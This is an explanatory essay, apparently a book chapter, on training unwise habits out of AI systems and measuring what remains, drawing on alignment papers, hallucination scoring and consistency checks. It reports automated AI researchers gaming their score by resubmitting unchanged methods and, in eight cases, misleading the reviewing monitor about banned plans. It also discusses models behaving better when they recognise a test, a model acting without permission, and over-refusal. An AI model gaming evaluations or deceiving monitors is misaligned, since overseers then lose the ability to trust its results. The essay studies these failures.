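Many unwise habits are harder to detect than a wrong sum but easier to detect than a bad decision about a house. Nobody can define flattery as exactly as a wrong answer, for example, but people can write test questions that reveal it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examined whether AI systems could train such habits out of other AI systems with little human help. The work came out of a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

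They chose ten failures. Some are follies in people too, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, lying under pressure, hiding one's uncertainty, and grabbing power for no good reason. The others were:

- making claims that a source doesn't support
- letting someone's demographic group shape what the model writes about them
- revealing private information
- gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
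- obeying a harmful request because of a clever disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in a document.

For each failure, five copies of an automated researcher built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model. If the method passed, the copy used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score, and posted the result where the other four could build on it.

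The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. If a model resists flattery in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores about 25%. If it makes no progress on the third, it scores zero, however well it does on the others.

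High scores on those tests could mean that a method had only taught the model to do well on them. Chen and colleagues therefore held back one more test for each failure, and the model trained with the leading method did better on it than the untrained model in all ten cases. They also had another AI system invent new situations and hold conversations designed to provoke the failure. The trained models behaved better in nearly all of these comparisons. When the automated researchers worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

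The costs support the priority claim better than anything in the trials with people. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, plus the computer chips for training. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the automated researchers, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning automated method was selected from about 150, so its score partly reflected luck. Even so, the automated researchers greatly reduced a known failure for a few hundred dollars.

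The winning methods did more than remove bad behaviour. To make a bad habit less likely, the automated researchers mostly gave the model a good one to practise. For flattery, 98% of the proposed methods had the model practise its own honest answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer a better response to a worse one. About three-quarters of all the methods used text that the model had written itself. As with the mathematical problems, the model was usually already capable of the better behaviour.

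Some of the automated researchers also showed the kind of behaviour they were supposed to be training out. Chen and colleagues found rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The monitors may have missed other cases, but none of the reported methods came from these 39 attempts.

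### What the check for side effects missed

Training away one fault can weaken something else. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, arithmetic word problems, and following precise instructions, such as writing without commas. They rejected a method only if the trained model scored worse than the original on one of these tests and the margins of error of the two scores did not overlap.

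With 200 or 300 questions in each test, that rule catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for the reported method in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in half of them. All of those methods passed. Arithmetic scores fell by 10 points in the case about gaming a measure. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is much less likely to explain a fall in instruction-following in all ten cases.

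Klein warned that managers count the errors they prevent and overlook what they lose by preventing them. AI companies could do the same. A company that measures lying more carefully than instruction-following might report that its model lies less often without noticing that it also follows instructions less well. The three tests also leave out most of what people want from an adviser. A model could lose its tact, or its willingness to raise an awkward subject, and still get the same score in arithmetic.

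### Why someone had to name the failures first

The automated researchers needed a score to improve, which requires a test for each failure. Chen and colleagues therefore list unknown and rare failures as the first problem for this kind of work. People chose the ten failures and the tests, and read about 25 examples and 25 of a model's responses before accepting each test.

The failures also had to be common, because Chen and colleagues used a test only if the untrained model scored below 90% on it, which left room for improvement. The average test had about 200 questions, which gives only a 2% chance of catching a disastrous failure that happens in one conversation in 10,000. A check for such a rare mistake can still be worth having if the mistake could ruin someone. Automated training is therefore weakest on the errors that may be most important to prevent, although researchers can try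 to provoke a rare failure instead of waiting for it.

An earlier system had the same strengths and also needed a named failure to work on. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that an automated agent reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to obey a harmful request.

Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's training in good behaviour. The researchers tested the results with conversations designed to provoke all ten failures. The best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65%, while the model Anthropic released scored 72%. On those ten failures, a small effort aimed at known errors came close to the result of a far larger one. Nobody measured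 what else the full training taught the released model. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that the researchers didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Teaching judgement directly

Johnson and colleagues think that wise AI needs more than a list of things to avoid. They say people need wisdom for problems they can't solve by calculation, including those where the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the choice will change what the person wants. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories about what might happen, and formal tools such as risk scores.

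These strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, but a person who knows both still has to decide which one applies. Johnson and colleagues attribute this choice to *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Its three tasks are finding the information a strategy needs, settling conflicts between strategies, and checking that the result makes sense.

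One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She could follow the rule "trust your judgement" or the rule "trust people who know more", and both have served her well. She is wise because she notices that the second rule applies here. A list of common medical errors might not have helped her, since relying on her own expertise is normally right.

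Johnson and colleagues doubt that anyone could write out all the wise rules for a machine, since good rules of thumb tend to apply only in particular areas of life. They expect a complete list to fail for the same reasons that earlier AI programs built from hand-written rules did, and would prefer systems that learn from experience and from other people. The same difficulty affects lists of follies less seriously, which is a real advantage of starting with errors. A list of ten follies is useful even if there are a thousand more, whereas a rulebook for wise action is of little help in a situation that it doesn't cover.

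They object that ordinary training usually assesses a model's outputs and ignores the reasoning behind them. Suppose raters reward a model for telling a man to see a lawyer before he signs a contract. The model might have given that advice because the contract was unusual, or it might recommend lawyers to everybody. The raters can't tell which, but only the second kind of model would also recommend a lawyer for a two-line agreement to borrow a neighbour's lawnmower. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, a model trained this way might often copy a wise person's decisions without having a wise person's metacognition.

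Johnson and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could first train a model to choose the right strategy, for instance by recognising when it ought to be humble, and then train it to carry out that strategy. Or they could ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward it only if both are right. Both remedies are difficult because a model's account of its own reasoning may be false. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models make up explanations that don't match what produced their answers. A model rewarded for naming the right strategy may learn to name it without changing how it answers.

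They also consider whether training could ever be enough, and compare current models to a squirrel that will never talk however much language it hears. Their reason is that language models produce one token at a time without explicit planning, but this isn't a strong reason because they also mention evidence that models plan ahead to some extent, for example to make a poem rhyme.

Many of their proposals aim to catch errors. Developers could make a system stop at certain points to check whether its reasoning is coherent, and pause it when its confidence falls below a set level. A separate part of the system, much like Minsky's B-brain, could do nothing but criticise the main part's answers. Even a simple prompt may help. In one study they cite, asking a model "could you be wrong?" led it to bring up possible errors and biases. Hiding uncertainty is one of the ten failures that the automated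 researchers reduced, so intellectual humility can count either as a skill to teach or as the absence of a fault.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest a bias toward inaction, where a system doesn't act if doing so risks harm by any of several conflicting human standards. This suits a system that might do something irreversible, but it becomes very restrictive as the standards multiply. If ten standards each independently ruled out a random tenth of possible actions, only about 35% of actions would pass them all. Inaction can also break a standard. If Xiong can only get his relative to take his medication by lying, lying breaks one standard and letting him go without it breaks another. Johnson and colleagues recognise that the rule needs supervision, because a system has to learn what the conflicting standards are and avoid overconfidence about them. Doing that already takes a good deal of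 judgement.

Their article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment in which a system became wiser. The evidence for training out known failures is much stronger, partly because such failures are much easier to measure.

### Learning from wise people

Even if nobody can define wisdom, a developer could train a model to imitate wise people. Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, a prize-winning entry in the AI Impacts competition, compares this method with three others. Leong describes his ratings of the methods as "essentially hot-takes".

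| Approach | How it would work | A main worry for Leong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Train a separate model on the words of each wise person | Getting enough good material, and the person's consent |
| Direct | Train one model on demonstrations of wise advice and people's ratings of it | The model may learn to please the raters |
| Principled | Work out what wisdom is and build a system on those principles | Wisdom is probably too varied for anyone to finish |
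| Scattergun | Show people sayings and stories chosen from a fixed list | The sayings don't fit together, and the list can't grow |

Leong prefers imitation, mainly because it is easier to check. One may have to follow advice for years to find out whether it is wise, but one can ask a particular woman whether she would have given it. A model that deceives its trainers about what she would have said also seems less dangerous to him than one that deceives them about what is true. A user who consults several imitated advisers will see them disagree, and so may be less inclined to trust any one of them blindly.

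The developer still has to choose whom to imitate, and psychologists' tests of wisdom often give conflicting results about who is wise. Leong accepts that this choice is subjective, but replies that the choice of raters in direct training is just as subjective, though less visibly, and that different developers could choose different people to imitate.

Another objection to imitation is that a model may copy wise decisions without the reasoning behind them. Leong's partial answer is that living advisers could write out their reasoning in full, including steps so obvious that they would normally skip them. They could also answer new questions in areas where the model's predictions of their answers are least certain. That would help, but the carpenter who can't describe the cuts she avoids will leave them out of her written reasoning too. Imitation may therefore teach a model less about what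 a wise person avoids than about what she does.

Leong also worries about mixing advice from different sources. Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but someone who follows half of each may do badly at both. Lists of errors have a similar problem, because turning down a well-paid job is a mistake on one of these paths and sensible on the other. A system trained to treat that as an error would push everyone towards the same kind of life. It is safest to remove errors that nearly everyone rejects, whatever path they are on.

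### A few prohibitions, and judgement for the rest

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, combines the two approaches. It sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies on cultivated judgement.

The earlier cost model partly supports this division. Suppose someone asks a system for help with a step that could be part of making a biological weapon. If a harmful answer would be a million times as bad as a helpful one is good, the system should answer only if it is more than 99.9999% sure that answering is safe. Nobody's judgement is that reliable, so a fixed rule loses very little by leaving judgement out. A fixed rule is also harder to argue with. If the system weighs every case afresh, a clever user can keep trying to persuade it that his case is an exception.

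Prohibitions are also convenient because they can't conflict the way "be honest" and "keep him healthy" did for Xiong. A system can obey any number of them at once by doing nothing. But for the same reason, a long list of them would make it easy for a system to avoid blame by being useless. A man who asks whether to tell his brother about an affair needs someone to think about the brother, the marriage and how the news might come out otherwise. No prohibition would help much with that, and a rule against discussing other people's marriages would prevent the conversation.

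A design that combines prohibitions with cultivated judgement is therefore consistent with the case for avoiding known errors first, but it does not assume that wisdom consists in avoiding them. How well it works depends on how good that judgement is, which is much harder to test than whether the system obeys its prohibitions.

### Checking decisions before they are final

An AI system can also help people avoid unwisdom without being wise itself. One example is the decision sanity-checker in *Potentially useful projects*, a language model that would flag egregiously bad decisions. Leong took the idea from a list of projects for a fellowship on AI and human reasoning. The description raises the questions of what information and what infrastructure the tool would need, both of which are difficult to answer.

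The checker needs this information because many bad decisions look reasonable without it. If the father who worked in another city had asked about taking a weekend job to cover his rent, a checker given only his budget would have approved. It would have objected only if it had been told that he took the first job to see more of his children. People would have to tell the checker their reasons as well as their plans, perhaps months in advance, and some would not want to.

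The infrastructure matters because it can reduce false alarms. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a year, ten of them disastrous, and that the checker catches 80% of disasters but also flags 5% of sound decisions. If the checker reviews every decision, it will raise about 500 false alarms to catch eight disasters, and people will soon stop reading its warnings. Now suppose it reviews only the 200 largest decisions, which include eight of the ten disasters. It will catch about six of them and raise about ten false alarms, so about two in five of its warnings will be right. Choosing which decisions to check could improve the tool more than a better language model would.

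The proposal also covers people who know they are making a terrible decision. Such a person would learn nothing from a warning. The checker could help only by alerting somebody else, such as a board or a second official who has to sign. Then it matters who controls the checker, because a minister who plans to do something reckless is unlikely to install a tool that reports him.

Leong's list includes a more modest version that would warn people about social media posts they may regret. It would assess the posts against the writer's own values, so it would need no general theory of what is wise. A woman about to post an insult at midnight could say the next morning whether the warning was right. After fifty posts she would know whether to keep using the tool, whereas users of a tool for rare disasters would get no such feedback.

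Researchers could use the racing case that the Paris students faced to test a sanity-checker on people. They would randomly give half the participants a checker and the other half the same amount of time to think without one, then compare how many in each group chose to race. They would also need a case where racing is the right choice, which the Paris study lacked, to find out whether the checker simply told everyone to withdraw.

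## Measuring an AI system's wisdom by its mistakes

After a company trains unwise habits out of an AI system, counting the remaining mistakes is the easiest way to measure how much wiser the system has become, but the count can be badly misleading. For example, three systems might each get the same 100 questions. System A says "I don't know" every time. System B answers everything and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. System C gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 25.

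A wins if we count only mistakes, and no competitor could beat it on that measure, but B wins if we count only right answers. The table shows the totals if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and silence earns nothing.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*k*) | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| 9 | 0 | −100 | 25 |
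| 20 | 0 | −320 | −30 |

C comes first whenever *k* is between two-thirds and 14. Below that range, B's guesses gain it more than they lose, and above it, even C's five mistakes outweigh its right answers. If C knows as much as B, answering the other 25 questions would have given it 10 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. That is a 40% success rate, so by the earlier threshold for when to answer, C was right not to answer them at any *k* above two-thirds.

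The totals also give every question equal weight. If B's 20 mistakes were about old films and C's five were about doses of heart medicine, a hospital would be safer with B.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many popular tests of language models set *k* at zero, so B would rank first on them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten of these tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under the tenth's marking instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

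On a test that doesn't penalize mistakes, a guess can never score lower than no answer. The researchers asked a model called DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing scores 1/365 of a point on average, while not answering scores zero. If a mistake lost one point, the same guess would lose 0.99 of a point on average. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores on tests without this penalty will therefore tend to keep the version that guesses when it is unsure. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which publishes results on several of these tests.

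Kalai and colleagues also argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, makes some errors almost inevitable. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. They note that a model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", like System A, but it would then have failed to learn what the text contains. Later training can teach a model to admit uncertainty, unless the tests that developers care about penalize such answers.

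The paper proposes stating the penalty in the question. For example, a question could include the instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Testers then don't have to choose one correct value of *k*. They can try several, and a good system will hold back more often as the penalty rises.

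But stating the penalty removes the part of the task that most needs judgement, which is working out how serious a mistake would be. A woman who asks whether the mushrooms in her basket are safe to eat doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer. A wise adviser would recognise the danger without being told, but a system could follow stated penalties perfectly and still answer her as if little depended on being right.

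### What happened when mistakes lost points

A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), applied penalties to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, such as which years a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president. In February 2026 the researchers gave the questions to four leading models. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

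The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions when the question included no information about scoring. They are calculated from rounded scores, so some may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Abstained, with safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
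| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard prevented far more wrong answers than right ones. With it, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones per hundred questions. For all four models, the safeguard is worth using if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. But it lowered every model's accuracy score, so a company that wanted to top an ordinary leaderboard would leave it out.

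Just telling the models about the penalty helped too. With one point off for each mistake, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question when the instructions explained the scoring, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The other two models improved less. Training can have the same effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the size of the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between right answers and wrong ones.

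With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the instructions included the stakes. System A would have outscored them all. A model that scored below zero at a penalty of 9 got fewer than 90% of its chosen answers right, although the scoring made it sensible to answer only when more than 90% sure. This is overconfidence, one of the best-known human biases, and the test detects it without asking a model how confident it is.

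Asking a system directly how confident it is can mislead. Some tests report a *calibration error*, the gap between how sure a system says it is and how often it is right. The *Nature* article points out that a system could have no calibration error if it got every answer wrong and said each time that it was 0% confident. The person in an earlier example who answered by coin toss and claimed to be 50% sure did well for the same reason.

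The negative scores don't show that people should prefer a silent system to these models. Many people couldn't answer SimpleQA's questions without looking them up, and the scores are negative because of penalties that suit a question about medicine better than one about a vice president. The researchers also used each model's default settings and didn't try to make the comparison between companies fair.

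### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

SimpleQA works because somebody knows the answers. For most questions that call for wisdom, nobody knows the answer, or nobody will for years. *Consistency checks* avoid this problem by asking a system several related questions and looking for answers that can't all be right. If a system says that a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election and a 70% chance of not winning it, we know before the vote that at least one figure is wrong.

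Programmers have tested ordinary software in a similar way since at least the 1990s. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for AI systems whose decisions people can't judge directly. They found that a chess program gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers *added* a serious crime to his record. We can tell that something went wrong in that case without knowing who deserves bail.

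The following year Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into a systematic test with ten checks. They measured inconsistency by how much money a clever gambler could be sure of making from a forecaster's figures, which is the Dutch book from the earlier discussion of betting. For a forecast *p* of an event and a forecast *q* of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

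−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This value is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.057. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the second error is worse because a forecast of 89% implies 11% for the other, and an 11% chance is very different from a 1% chance.

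The table shows five of the checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on questions from forecasting websites. The last two columns show the correlation between consistency and accuracy across the models tested, first on those questions and then on questions based on news articles. A positive figure means more consistent models forecast better.

| Check | Failure rate | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
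| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Winning the final can't be likelier than reaching it | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The forecast for two events together must fit the forecasts for each | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The chance of one event, times the chance of a second if the first happens, must equal the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

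People make some of these mistakes too. Their answers change with the wording of a question, and they often think a detailed story is more likely than the same story with fewer details. The rates are weak evidence about today's models, since o1-mini is two years old.

The first row shows the risk of relying on any single check. On the news questions, models whose forecasts for opposites added up properly were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The last check correlated much more strongly with accuracy on both sets, perhaps because it is hard to pass without some understanding of how events are connected. But the researchers tested only a few models, and better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that consistency makes a forecaster accurate.

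Paleka and colleagues also tested whether removing contradictions improves forecasts. They built a forecaster that asked a model related questions, found contradictions among the answers and adjusted the figures to remove them. It became more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but not reliably on other checks, and removing this known error did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. A system can be consistent without any knowledge, since one that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and on rewording.

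Inconsistency is more useful as a reason for doubt than as an error to correct. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment checked for consistency, and it worked because the model abstained when its answers disagreed. Making the answers agree would not have added to the model's knowledge.

The same method can reveal unwise advice. Suppose a brother and sister disagree about whether their father should move into a care home. Each describes the disagreement to the same system, fairly and in full, and it tells each that they are right and the other is being selfish. A researcher can tell that the system has flattered at least one of them without knowing where the father should live.

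### Why each test needs a partner

A system could pass the care-home test by telling every family the same thing. Its advice would be consistent but useless to a family whose father gets lost on the way to the shops. So a tester needs to check both that the advice stays the same when it should and that it changes when the facts change.

Over-refusal, or declining requests that a system should have met, is the clearest case. If a company tests its system only on 50 requests for help with crimes, a system that refuses everything will get a perfect score. A 50-request companion test uses harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a novelist asking how detectives recognise a poisoning. A system that refuses everything scores 100% on the first test and 0% on the second, while one that never refuses scores 0% and 100%. Both average 50%, even though neither can distinguish harmful requests from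 harmless ones. The geometric mean, which was used for the automated researchers' scores, gives both of them zero.

Tests for prejudice have a similar gap. The *Nature* article describes a test called BBQ, in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim who both ran from the scene of an explosion, and asks who planted the bomb. A system that names the Muslim has relied on a stereotype. But a system that always answers "I don't know" gets full marks on questions like this, so a tester also needs questions that include who planted the bomb.

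| Failure | A useless way to avoid it | Partner test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating falsehoods | Always say "I don't know" | Questions that the system can answer |
| Helping criminals | Refuse every request | Harmless requests that sound alarming |
| Flattering the user | Disagree with everyone | Users who are right |
| Relying on stereotypes | Never draw a conclusion | Stories that settle the matter |
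| Changing advice without a reason | Give everyone the same advice | Details that should change the advice |

Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, show why a count of mistakes needs a second measure beside it. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini looks far better by its count of mistakes, but it could have abstained on many questions it would have got right. When told always to give its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining had therefore lost it about 6 right answers in every hundred questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones, which makes it much better than guessing for nearly any purpose.

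A few failures can be measured on their own because they have no serious opposite. Kalai and colleagues mention models that begin too many replies with "Certainly", a habit that a developer can measure and remove without affecting much else.

Pairing tests also changes what they measure. A system can pass one test by always doing the same thing, but to pass both it has to tell two kinds of case apart, which is a large part of what people mean by judgement. To that extent, the two counts of mistakes together measure more than the absence of mistakes. But testers can use only cases where they agree on the right response. Nearly everyone would help the novelist, so testers can use that case. The case of Xiong, who has to lie to get his relative to take his medication, would probably not appear in either test, because the testers couldn't agree which one it belonged in.

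### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Johnson and colleagues want tests that cover cases like Xiong's. They argue that wisdom lies in how someone chooses an approach to a problem, so a tester has to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. They also want each problem to contain as much detail as a real situation, since no one could wisely answer "Should I tell my brother?" without knowing more.

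One proposal is to start from the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. A system would get a social dilemma, or a choice between two things that are hard to compare, and would reflect on what to do next. Human experts would score the reflection against criteria written in advance. Other AI models could take over the scoring if their marks matched the experts'. Some of the problems should be ones an AI system might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request.

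This would let testers give credit for a good answer to a question with no agreed solution, which counting mistakes cannot do. It could also reveal when a system reached sensible advice through bad reasoning. But Swartwood's objection to the Berlin test, that someone can talk wisely and still decide badly, is even stronger for language models. A language model has been trained on more wise-sounding prose than any person has read, and its written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

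The scoring could also go wrong. According to the *Nature* article, AI models acting as judges have sometimes accepted long answers that were wrong, even in mathematics. If human experts are also swayed by length and polish, their marks will match the models' marks, but the agreement will show only that both prefer the same style.

Partner tests can reveal part of why a system gave its advice without relying on anyone's explanation. If a system advised a man to see a lawyer, and its stated reason is that his contract was unusual, a tester can make the contract ordinary and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the explanation was false or at least incomplete. Changing one detail at a time takes longer than reading an explanation, but it shows which details the advice depends on, and the results are much harder to fake.

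Johnson and colleagues accept that no test before release can establish whether an AI system is wise. They think that people will judge a system's wisdom by living with it, and that companies should therefore introduce such systems slowly.

### Systems that have seen the test

A test also loses value once a system has learned from it. The psychologists' tasks appear in published articles that models learn from, so Johnson and colleagues would keep the structure of each problem and change its surface details. A dilemma about a dying aunt's jewellery could become one about a retiring partner's share of a dental practice. Another defence is to keep some questions secret. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, has a private set for checking whether a model has merely learned the public ones.

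Forecasting offers a neater defence against leaked answers, because the answers don't exist yet. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions whose answers won't be known until 2028. But a developer could still train a model to pass the checks, and an experiment by Paleka and colleagues showed that a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They suggest using a second system to keep inventing new checks that the model is likely to fail.

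A system might also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it gives reckless advice in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests in five. The tester will measure a failure rate of 2%, and asking more questions of the same kind will only measure that 2% more precisely. The tester needs questions that the system can't distinguish from real ones. The best source of those is real conversations, but using them raises privacy problems.

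Failures are more informative than passes. A system may pass because it is sound, because it has learned the answers or because it noticed it was being tested, but none of these explains a failure. A failure can still be misleading if the question was faulty or the marker made a mistake, but a person can usually find that out by reading the conversation.

### When a failed test is enough

A company deciding whether to release a system can therefore learn a lot from a test that doesn't measure wisdom. Suppose a company plans to release a new model to the public next month, but shelves the release because, in internal tests, the model sometimes does things that nobody has given it permission to do.

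The decision doesn't require knowing how wise the model is. The model might give better advice about marriages and careers than any system before it, but good advice doesn't make up for acting without permission. One serious fault is enough to rule the model out, as it was for the car with failed brakes.

If the model stayed within its scope every time, the company would have one less reason to hold it back, but no new reason to think it wise, because a system that did nothing would also stay within its scope.

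Even this decision takes some judgement beyond the test results. Somebody has to decide in advance that staying within scope matters enough to test, and then how often the model can fail before it is too unreliable to release. Shelving the model is also a loss to people who would have used it well. With a fault as serious as acting without permission, a company can accept that loss without measuring it exactly. If the fault were a tendency to flatter, the company would have to weigh the harm to the people the model flattered against the good it might do for everyone else, and a count of failures would reflect only the harm.
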